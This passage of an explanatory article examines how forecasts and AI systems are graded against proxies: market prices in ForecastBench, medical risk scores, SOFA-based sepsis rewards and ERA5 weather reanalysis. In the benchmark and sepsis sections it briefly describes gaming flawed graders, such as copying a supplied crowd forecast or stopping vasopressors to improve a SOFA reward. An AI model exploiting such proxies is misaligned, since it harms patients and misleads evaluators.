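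A later price can also serve as a label for an earlier forecast. Suppose a rocket has a 50% chance of passing a test in February, and its chance of reaching orbit by June is 90% if it passes and 30% if it fails. In December, then, its chance of reaching orbit is 60%. The final outcome has a variance of 0.24 around that figure, while an accurate price after the test is 0.30 away from it either way, a variance of 0.09. Both average 60%, so the later price is less noisy and adds no bias, provided the market prices the test result correctly. Temporal-difference learning in games relies on the same idea when it uses the value of a later position as the target for an earlier one.

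*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to forecast what will happen to announced company takeovers. The training target is a weighted average of the deal's outcome and the probability implied by market prices seven days after the forecast. The market probability has a weight of 0.3 when the deal is announced, and this weight falls to zero as the deal approaches its end. If a deal turned out badly and market prices had implied a 20% chance of that, the target at announcement would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is less extreme than 1, but the outcome still has most of the weight, so the model can learn to disagree with the market.

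### How benchmarks score unresolved questions

The simplest policy is to score forecasts only after the events resolve. Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), does this with forecasts collected at set times.

Half of the questions in ForecastBench, one of the best-known AI forecasting benchmarks, come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the rest come from databases of economic and other statistics. For its first published results, the benchmark graded resolved market questions against outcomes and unresolved ones against the crowd's latest forecast. Some models had an earlier crowd forecast in their prompts. If a question was unresolved and the crowd's forecast had not changed, such a model could get a perfect score by repeating the number it had been given. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports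 that the leading models still did only about as well as the median forecast of ordinary people, and significantly worse than the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

The current tournament leaderboard bases its market scores on resolved questions, according to an analysis of the benchmark's code and data by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. It still uses the price, but as an adjustment for difficulty. A forecaster's adjusted score on a question is

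(p − Y)² − (m − Y)²,

where m is the market price on the day the forecast is due. Copying that price scores zero, but a better forecaster can score below zero, so there is no ceiling at the market. For two forecasters who answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score changes both by the same amount and leaves the gap between them intact. The adjustment matters when they answer different questions. It then favors whoever had more questions on which the market was easy to beat.

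That could affect the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. The superforecasters made one set of forecasts, in July 2024, while some AI systems have answered thousands of later questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. But the superforecasters' questions were balanced in this respect, and correcting for the difference moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

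Outcomes can also take years to arrive. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, more than two years after they answered them. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the comparison, but the delay is clear in the data. For now, a benchmark that scores only resolved questions provides little evidence about long-range forecasting.

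The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, converts the scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always forecasts 50% gets 50 (*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). Entrants on the tournament leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi, the best-known AI challenger, scored 76.6.

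Dominus then tested whether any of 527 forecasters had beaten the market. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly better than the market if tested alone. These results don't show that nobody can beat the market, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, which usually leaves little error for a better forecaster to correct.

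## Medicine: risk scores in place of patient outcomes

Doctors estimate a patient's chance of survival with risk scores, since no market sets a price on it. A risk score is a formula or model that turns a patient's age, symptoms and test results into the probability of an event such as death.

One patient's survival is weak evidence of whether a single decision was good, so it takes many patients to show that one way of deciding is better than another. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. If a better rule for admitting such patients lowered the death rate from 11% to 9%, hospitals would have to apply the old and new rules to about 1,800 patients each before the difference reached twice its standard error.

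The model in that study starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts points for each characteristic. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then turns the total, s, into a probability. A total of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. Being over 85 adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to 14%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises it to 30% or higher. In about 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died.

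### Treatment hidden in the training data

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One of the project's systems learned simple rules from the records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

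Some invented figures show how this happens.

| Patients | Death rate at home | Death rate in the hospital | Share admitted | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 8% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Without asthma | 12% | 9% | 50% | 10.5% |

If r₀ is a group's death rate at home, r₁ its death rate in the hospital and t the share admitted, the rate in the records is m = tr₁ + (1 − t)r₀. As an estimate of the risk at home, this has an error of

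b = m − r₀ = −t(r₀ − r₁).

The error is largest for patients whom doctors nearly always admit and who benefit most from admission. The better the doctors' past decisions were, the more a score based on their records will underestimate the danger of sending those patients home. The formula also assumes that the patients sent home were otherwise like those admitted. But doctors send healthier patients home, which makes the score underestimate the danger even more.

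Suppose an AI triage system has one free bed and two patients, one with asthma and one without. If it admits the asthma patient, the expected number of deaths is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. If it admits the other, the number is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29. A grader that relies on the recorded rates would give a higher score for admitting the patient without asthma, whose recorded risk is 10.5%. Training against that grader would teach the system to send asthma patients home, causing nine extra deaths for every 100 such pairs.

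Testing the score on new patients from the same hospitals will not reveal the problem, because doctors treat those patients the same way. Old outcomes don't help either. If the system recommends home care for a past asthma patient, an evaluator who looks up the result will usually find that the patient survived, but after treatment in intensive care. Real outcomes can correct a reference model only if they follow from the decision the evaluator is grading. In football, the skill of frequent shooters affects xG in a similar way, but distorts the estimates far less.

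The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they ranked patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could see the weight on asthma and change it. A neural network could have contained similar patterns that the team could not see. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women also received especially intensive care.

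Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both accurate and readable. Like the earlier model, it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw the term behind such a prediction. Deleting the asthma term sets its effect to zero, which is still too low if asthma raises the risk at home. The right value is hard to learn from the records because so few asthma patients went without intensive care.

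Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the uncorrected model suits health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and the 8.6% is unbiased for that purpose.

### Heart-risk equations and a changing population

A score can also go out of date. For years, US doctors used the pooled cohort equations (PCE) to estimate a person's 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT, based on more recent data.

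Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, compared the two sets of equations in 193,885 Californians aged 40 to 75. None had diabetes or known heart or artery disease, or had taken statins in the previous two years. The table gives the predicted and observed 10-year rates in the two highest risk groups. The two sets sort patients differently, so their groups contain different people.

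| Equations and predicted risk | Average prediction | Observed, all patients | Observed, no statins during follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, 7.5% to under 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| PCE, 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% to under 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| PREVENT, 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% |

The PCE predicted more than twice the observed rate in its top group. Its error there was 8.8 percentage points, for which the break-even formula σ²/b² gives about 10, so the outcomes of ten patients would measure the group's average risk as well as the equations did. PREVENT's error in its top group was 0.4 points, so breaking even would take thousands of patients.

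PREVENT also did better in other US studies. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with cardiovascular deaths in a national sample. PREVENT scored 1.13 and the PCE 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, which covers 298,276 patients, the PCE overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were close to the observed rates.

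Even a newer score needs checking in each new population. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports that among 63,845 Chinese men, the PCE overestimated risk by 34.9% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%.

One explanation for the PCE's errors is that preventive treatment has become more common since its data were collected, which brings back the problem of hidden treatment. Almost half of the Californian patients started statins during the study, and PREVENT's predictions match a population in which many people take them. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. PREVENT was better calibrated overall but more biased for this decision. Among patients who never took statins, the PCE was closer to the observed rates, and PREVENT's predictions were about five percentage points too low in its highest-risk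 group.

The last column probably overstates the risk without statins. Lee and colleagues counted people as statin users if they filled a prescription before their first heart attack or stroke, or before the study ended. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year had at most two years to fill one, while someone who stayed healthy had ten. People who had early heart attacks were therefore more likely to be counted as nonusers. In PREVENT's top group, 9.3% of users and 17.5% of nonusers had an event. The drug alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because only 11% of statin users had it for more than 80% of the follow-up period. People who start statins also differ from those who don't.

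US guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2026 and changed the treatment thresholds. PREVENT's estimates tend to be 40–50% lower than the PCE's (Guideline Central, *Dyslipidemia 2026*, 2026). The guideline recommends treatment from a 10-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3% (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, 2026). A 3% risk on PREVENT is roughly equivalent to the old PCE threshold of 7.5% (epocrates, *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model*, 2026).

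A lower threshold can make up for lower risk estimates, but only if evaluators update both the score and the threshold. Suppose an AI system suggests discussing a statin with a patient whose PREVENT risk is 4%. The suggestion follows the 2026 guideline, but a grader that combined the new score with the old threshold would mark it as overtreatment.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

Some scores accurately predict the wrong target. US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programs that provide extra nursing and primary care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score in 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict medical costs.

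The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, distrust and discrimination all contribute to this difference.

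As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically selected patients for its program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above this cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

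They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted costs and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted chronic illnesses. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

The number of recorded illnesses is an imperfect target too, because a patient with poor access to care may have undiagnosed conditions. But the measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

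An AI system that chose patients by medical need would get a poor grade against the cost score whenever it preferred a sicker patient with lower expected costs. Correcting the score with real costs would not help, because those costs already contain the bias. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but removed little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation based on the score alone.

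### Rewards for sepsis treatment

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with repeated doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Researchers use reinforcement learning on hospital records to train policies that choose these doses. The simplest reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *medR* that this reward is too noisy. It also arrives only at the end of a stay, so it does little to show which of many doses helped.

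Many researchers therefore add rewards based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates six organ systems and gives higher scores to sicker patients. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) applies this to a language-model agent. After each step, the agent receives

−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 tanh(change in lactate),

minus a small penalty if SOFA stays the same above zero. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis, and the tanh function limits how much a single change can count. If SOFA falls from 10 to 8 and lactate falls by 1, the reward is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77. Survival adds 15 points at the end and death subtracts 15, while breaking treatment guidelines costs 10. The whole total is then scaled down and capped. The agent's grade thus mixes a bedside score with the real outcome, much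 as chess developers mix evaluations with results.

*medDreamer* (2025) uses the same combination of SOFA, lactate and survival. *TECM* (2025) trains a policy with SOFA-based rewards to give heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to surgical patients with sepsis.

SOFA is a flawed reward because treatment directly changes part of the score. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which prefers SOFA to the final outcome as a reward, explains that SOFA rates circulation by vasopressor dose. On the original scale, a high dose scores 4 points, while low blood pressure without vasopressors scores 1. A policy could therefore improve the score by stopping the drug and letting blood pressure fall. Rewards for lactate and survival would discourage this only if the damage shows up in the records.

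Reward shaping provides earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ rates the patient's condition, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. With no discounting (γ = 1), the additions sum to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is always 0 once the stay ends, the sum is −Φ(first state), which no treatment can change. Survival alone then determines the best policy, even if Φ is a poor guide to health.

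The usual SOFA reward lacks this protection because a patient who finishes with a lower SOFA score still earns extra points. Xu and colleagues use differences in Φ but drop the survival reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their method either. A language model writes their reward functions, and they use survival only to help choose among them.

They compared several rewards for sepsis treatment on the records of 7,501 patients. To estimate how well each policy would do, they gave more weight to past cases in which doctors' decisions matched the policy's.

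| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Agreement with doctors among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.50 | not applicable |
| Trained on survival | −45.34 | 25.4% |
| Trained on SOFA | −13.12 | 27.5% |
| Trained on both | −17.73 | 27.5% |
| Best version of medR | −12.37 | 27.7% |

The survival reward looks far worse in the first column, but those values come from reward functions written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, not from patients' outcomes. Policies trained on similar rewards could have an advantage. The differences in the second column are small, and its measure uses a patient's survival as a sign that the doctors chose well, which is outcome bias. Xu and colleagues also found that the SOFA reward was poorly correlated with mortality.

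Tan, Chan and colleagues used a more independent test in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). They trained the same algorithm on records from 25,370 intensive-care stays with four different rewards: survival alone, survival with SOFA and lactate, survival with a warning score based on vital signs, and a reward learned from discharge summaries. For the last reward, a language model rated each patient's course from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed with clinicians' about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

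Tan and colleagues then measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and compared this distance with patients' outcomes, adjusting for age and severity. For the policy trained on discharge summaries, each standard deviation of distance was associated with 62% higher odds of death. The figure was about 65% for both the survival policy and the SOFA–lactate policy, so adding organ-failure scores showed no visible advantage for mortality. Distance from the discharge-summary policy had the strongest association with recovery. Each standard deviation was associated with 0.84 fewer days, out of seven, alive and without organ support.

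Retraining the policies on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam produced a similar but weaker pattern. These are associations, though, and the treatment problem affects them too. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, partly for reasons the records don't capture. If a policy recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differs most from it will tend to be the sickest, and they would do worse even if the policy's advice were bad. The policy trained on discharge summaries did favor minimal treatment for milder cases.

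Neither study treated patients according to its policies, and neither tested a predicted probability of death as the reward. Such a prediction would be less noisy than survival, but a model trained on ordinary hospital records could repeat the asthma mistake each time it scored a dose.

### Prognostic scores in randomized trials

Risk scores are much safer when used to adjust outcomes rather than replace them. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to a treatment or control group by chance and compare the groups' outcomes. Patients differ in how well they would have done anyway, which makes the comparison noisy. Adjusting for a prognostic score can remove some of this noise.

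Researchers first train a model on past patients to predict how someone will do on the control treatment. They fix the model before the trial, calculate a prediction m for every participant from information collected before randomization, and fit

Y = α + τA + βm + error,

where Y is the real outcome and A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the control group. The estimated effect of the treatment is τ. If m is five points too high for everyone, α absorbs the error. If m is useless, β will be close to zero. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, errors in m affect both groups alike on average. Even a score that wrongly treated asthma as protective would not favor either group. As with control variates in poker, a bad estimate wastes precision but doesn't bias the result in a large trial.

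The formula for the reduction in sample size is also the same as in poker. If the prediction and the outcome have a correlation of ρ, a trial that uses the prediction needs about 1 − ρ² times as many patients as one that doesn't. Suppose the outcome is a symptom score with a standard deviation of 8, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Without a prediction, they need about 251 patients per group. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 188, and 0.7 reduces it to 128. But if they plan for 0.7 and the true correlation is 0.5, the chance of detecting the effect with 128 patients per group falls to about 64%.

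A risk score usually reduces the number of patients needed by less when the outcome is death. Suppose half of the patients have a 2% risk of dying and the other half a 20% risk, and the score gives each patient's risk exactly. Differences in risk account for about 8% of the variance in who dies, and the rest is outcome noise that no baseline score can predict. Even this perfect score would therefore reduce the number of patients needed by only about 8%.

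Regulators accept the method with conditions. In its *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2021), the company Unlearn.AI asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to endorse its version of the method for middle- and late-stage trials. EMA adopted its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* in September 2022. In its replies to public comments, the agency agreed that a poor prediction model does not bias the estimated effect, but said it did not intend to single out one method.

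According to Brandt's *Covariate Adjustment* (2023), the opinion applies to trials with continuous outcomes, such as a symptom score. The method controls the false positive rate, but a company should justify using it instead of ordinary adjustment for a single characteristic. Højbjerre-Frandsen (2025) reviews proofs that linear adjustment for a prognostic score can be optimal under certain conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration advises companies to adjust for characteristics that strongly predict the outcome, according to the trade site GMP Compliance.

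There is still debate over whether a more precise trial should also be smaller. EFSPI (2026), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, reports skepticism about this at a meeting with EMA in May 2026. A trial also has to reveal side effects, measure secondary results and compare subgroups, and a score that predicts the main outcome does not necessarily reduce the number of patients needed for those tasks.

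## Weather: AI forecasts trained and scored on a reconstructed atmosphere

Weather forecasters can soon check their forecasts wherever somebody measured the weather, but most of the world has few instruments. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google forecasting model that learns partly from surface readings. These come from about 5,000 airport weather stations, 15,000 stations in regional networks (mostly in Europe and North America), and ships and buoys that provide about 3,000 readings an hour. By comparison, a standard global grid with a point every quarter of a degree has over a million points at the surface, and AI models typically also forecast 13 levels of the atmosphere above it.

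Each reading is also a noisy measure of its surroundings. A grid cell is about 25 km across, and a thermometer in a valley can read several degrees above or below the cell's average.

Reanalysis fills these gaps by combining past observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The model forecasts the next few hours. A program then adjusts this forecast toward the observations from that period, giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable. The adjusted forecast becomes the starting point for the next one. Where there are no observations, the model supplies the values.

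Suppose the model forecasts 20°C for a cell with an error variance of 1, and a station reads 23°C with an error variance of 4. The best weight on the station is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which gives 20.6°C. The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, lower than either source alone. But if the model always forecasts 2°C too low in that cell, the combined estimate will still be 1.6°C too low. Chess developers face the same tradeoff between noise and bias when they mix evaluations with results.

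A reanalysis estimates what happened on one occasion, whereas expected goals and risk scores estimate the average over many repetitions. It reduces measurement noise but keeps the luck in the weather itself, so a forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance is still graded on whether the reanalysis shows rain.

### One dataset for training and testing

The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025, *MAUSAM*) report that it takes in more than ten million observations a day and that practically all AI weather models are trained at least partly on it. It suits neural networks because it covers decades and has a value for every variable at every grid point.

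Researchers usually test the models on ERA5 too. For example, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) uses ERA5 both to start every forecast and to score it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI climate models. Developers must train them only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and the comparison uses ERA5 as the truth.

Testing on later years stops a model from scoring well by memorizing past weather. It does not reveal errors that ERA5 repeats every year, and a model that has learned those errors scores better by reproducing them. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that this unfairly favors AI models over physics-based ones, which were not designed to reproduce ERA5. They add that a reanalysis is made afterward, so it can include observations that were unavailable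 when a physics-based forecast began.

### Where ERA5 is weak

Rain is one of ERA5's known weaknesses. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations poorly constrain its surface precipitation and some of its climate trends. In India, for example, ERA5 uses no local rainfall measurements, so its rainfall estimates there depend heavily on the physical model. An AI model scored against ERA5 would be penalized for predicting the true rainfall wherever ERA5 was wrong.

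ERA5 also smooths out local extremes. Its physical model has a resolution of about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for ECMWF's operational analysis, the real-time estimate ECMWF uses to start its forecasts. According to *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), a study of a severe European storm, the operational analysis should show smaller and stronger weather features and be closer to the truth.

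ERA5 and the operational analysis disagree most about rare events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted heat records over land in 2022. A record was a temperature above ERA5's 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 records and the operational analysis had 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, which is 51% of ERA5's records and 40% of the operational analysis's. For temperatures in the hottest 10%, these shares were 65% and 75%.

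Some of the disagreement comes from constant differences between the datasets. The thresholds came from ERA5, so wherever the operational analysis is generally warmer, it tends to show extra records. Because the datasets disagree, two evaluators can grade the same forecasts of record heat on largely different events, though the disagreement does not show which dataset is right.

### Record heat: the winner depends on the reference

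Wessel and colleagues compared AI forecasts with those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each system produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. A system misses a record if the temperature turns out higher than in every member of its ensemble.

Google DeepMind's GenCast shows how much the reference matters. Researchers tested the same forecasts for 2020, from the IFS and a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5, against two references. With ERA5 as the truth, GenCast missed far fewer records than the IFS and did clearly better on every score for extremes. With the operational analysis as the truth, it missed about as many records as the IFS, and its scores for extremes were the worst of all the systems.

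The opposite happened with two newer AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), which their developers had adjusted to the operational analysis. Scored against that analysis for 2022, WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17% of records and WeatherGen missed 11–21%, depending on how far ahead they forecast, while the IFS missed 39–45%. Scored against ERA5, both still missed fewer records than the IFS. Their Brier scores for records were worse than the IFS's at three days ahead but better at three and a half days, when the forecasts are for daytime over most land.

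Most of the AI systems' losses against ERA5 came from records that appeared only in the operational analysis. Suppose an AI system gives such a record a 60% chance and the IFS gives it 10%. If the operational analysis is taken as the truth, the record happened, and the Brier scores are 0.16 for the AI system and 0.81 for the IFS. If ERA5 is taken as the truth, the record did not happen, and the scores are 0.36 and 0.01.

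A much simpler method gained a similar advantage from matching the reference. Forecasters often correct the IFS ensemble with a statistical formula, fitted to past errors, that shifts the ensemble's average and rescales its spread at each location. When Wessel and colleagues fitted this formula to the operational analysis, the corrected forecasts scored no better overall on ERA5 than the uncorrected IFS. When they fitted it to ERA5 instead, the corrected forecasts beat both operational AI systems on ERA5. The physical forecasts were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from correcting for how ERA5 differs from them.

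To help settle the question, the researchers used observations from 5,778 weather stations and defined records by each station's own history. The table compares these results with those based on the operational analysis. The last two columns show how much each AI system improved on the IFS's Brier score for forecasts of records three days ahead.

| System | Records missed, operational analysis | Records missed, stations | Improvement, operational analysis | Improvement, stations |
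|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 62–63% | – | – |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% | 21% | 7% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% | 24% | 10% |

The AI systems therefore still lead at these stations, but their lead by Brier score is less than half as large as when they are scored against the operational analysis. Some of the difference is probably station noise, since a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot capture every local peak. That would make all three systems miss more records and narrow the relative gap between them. The stations are also not a fully independent check, because both ERA5 and the operational analysis include their readings.

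Wessel and colleagues also tried to correct the scores for errors in the reference. They treated one dataset as the truth and estimated how often the other wrongly reported or missed an extreme. The basic formula is the same as the surrogate score for forecasts graded by an unreliable yes/no signal. That formula requires errors to be unrelated to the forecast, so they used a version that lets the error rates vary with it. After this correction, the AI systems beat the IFS whichever dataset was treated as the truth.

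The corrected scores are weaker evidence than the station results. One of them estimates how the systems would do against ERA5, yet scoring them directly against ERA5 put the IFS ahead for records three days out. The correction apparently misses some of the differences between the two datasets.

### The South Asian monsoon: stations and rain gauges

Gupta and colleagues tested seven AI models over India: FourCastNet, FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS. They compared the models' temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 with readings from 458 Indian Meteorological Department stations, with ERA5, and with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

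The average errors were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the seven models came closest to ERA5. The exception, Aurora, was trained on many datasets and came closest to ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5 and then adjusted to ECMWF's high-resolution data, was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the high-resolution forecasts after that. The models' errors were smallest against the kinds of data they were trained on.

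Against station measurements, AIFS and Aurora had the most accurate temperatures, FourCastNet and GraphCast had the most accurate east–west winds, and AIFS had the most accurate north–south winds. On a map of one-day temperature forecasts started on July 15, 2022, Aurora was among the models with larger errors relative to ERA5, while GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast had the smallest biases. A single day is weak evidence compared with a full year, but it shows how a model could score poorly against ERA5 and still predict station temperatures well.

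Station noise accounts for part of the 15–45%. Suppose a forecast typically differs from ERA5 by 1°C, and the station reading differs from ERA5 by 0.8°C for unrelated local reasons. The typical difference between forecast and station is then √(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28°C, or 28% more, even if ERA5 is exactly right about the grid cell. This effect should shrink as forecasts get worse. If the forecast's error grows to 2°C, the same noise adds only 8%. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse, with forecast errors at 15 days about twice as large when measured against stations as against ERA5, so noise in the readings probably isn't the whole explanation.

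The rainfall test used daily data from up to 6,995 gauges and covered GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, the three models that predict rain. All three came close to the national total for the season but slightly overestimated it. They predicted too much light rain and too little heavy rain, especially on days with more than 50 mm. Their rainfall distributions were close to ERA5's, so a test against ERA5 alone would have missed most of this problem.

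The ranking also depended on the year and on what the researchers measured. In 2024, GraphCast gave the most accurate one-day forecasts in all four regions studied, and AIFS was better at longer ranges. In 2022, GraphCast was better at most ranges. But GraphCast underestimated extreme rain the most, while AIFS came closest to the rain-gauge measurements of heavy rain. A flood forecaster might therefore prefer AIFS even in a year when GraphCast had the lower average error.

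Wind and splashing can make the gauges undercount rain, and gauges are sparse in places, so some of the models' apparent excess may come from measurements that are too low. The rainfall dataset is also an estimate, interpolated from the gauges onto a grid, though it does not come from a weather model.

### Should the reference match the training data?

Researchers usually score models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and the IFS and operational AI models against the operational analysis, so that differences between the two datasets don't count as forecast errors. If ERA5 is 1°C warmer than the operational analysis over a mountain range, a physics-based forecast that starts from the operational analysis will look 1°C too cold against ERA5, even if it predicts every later change correctly.

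Matching removes this penalty but gives the two models different tests. For record heat, about half of the events in one test may be missing from the other, and a smoother reference can be easier to predict. Each score measures how well a model forecasts its own version of the atmosphere, which is useful for checking whether it has learned how weather develops but less useful for deciding which forecast to rely on.

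In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Using ERA5 as the truth, they found that the AI models generally gave more informative forecasts of extremes in 2020. The results were broadly the same when they used the operational analysis instead, which is evidence that the choice of reference data may matter little.

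Their method explains much of this stability. Before scoring a model, they refitted its forecasts to the reference at each location, keeping only the forecasts' order from low to high. If a model always forecasts 2°C below the reference, this step removes the error. The scores therefore measure how much information a forecast contains, not its accuracy as issued. They also used a coarse 1.5-degree grid, which smooths out many of the local differences between ERA5 and the operational analysis.

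The second comparison also left out FuXi and rainfall, and used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the operational analysis. The developers of that version of GraphCast had adjusted it on data from 2016–2021, which includes the test year. GraphCast's lead in temperature shrank at short range. The study supports the claim that AI forecasts contain useful information about extremes whichever reference is used, but it doesn't contradict the finding that uncorrected forecasts can change rank.

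Rankings can also depend on the scoring method, even when all the forecasts are scored against the same reference. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues compared evaluation methods by starting three AI models and ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast from the same operational analysis and scoring them all against it. The physics-based model tended to do best when they counted only cases in which a record occurred, which leaves false alarms unpenalized. The AI models generally did better on scores that penalized false alarms.

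ERA5 is a sound reference when its errors affect both sides equally. The half-precision study compared each AI model with a copy that used less precise arithmetic. One of the models, Aurora 1.5, might have scored slightly worse against ERA5 because its developers had last trained it on operational analyses, but both copies would have lost about the same amount. The choice of reference can also matter less higher in the atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues found that NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with machine learning, forecast temperature at a height of about 1.5 km better than the IFS did, whichever of the two datasets was used for scoring.

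The critics have the stronger case on rain, mountain temperatures and heat records, and on any comparison between an AI model and a physics-based one. Evaluators should report results against more than one reference and include data from stations the model did not train on. They could also use station data to correct an ERA5 score, as Meta used expert reviews to correct a model's estimates. But most stations are in a few regions, so a correction based on them may be wrong elsewhere, such as in the Andes or central Africa.

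ERA5's successor, ERA6, will not end the problem. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues) reports that ECMWF has begun producing the new reanalysis, which will cover more than 75 years. Models trained on ERA5 may score worse against ERA6 only because the two reanalyses differ, and models retrained on ERA6 will inherit its errors instead.

### Learning from observations directly

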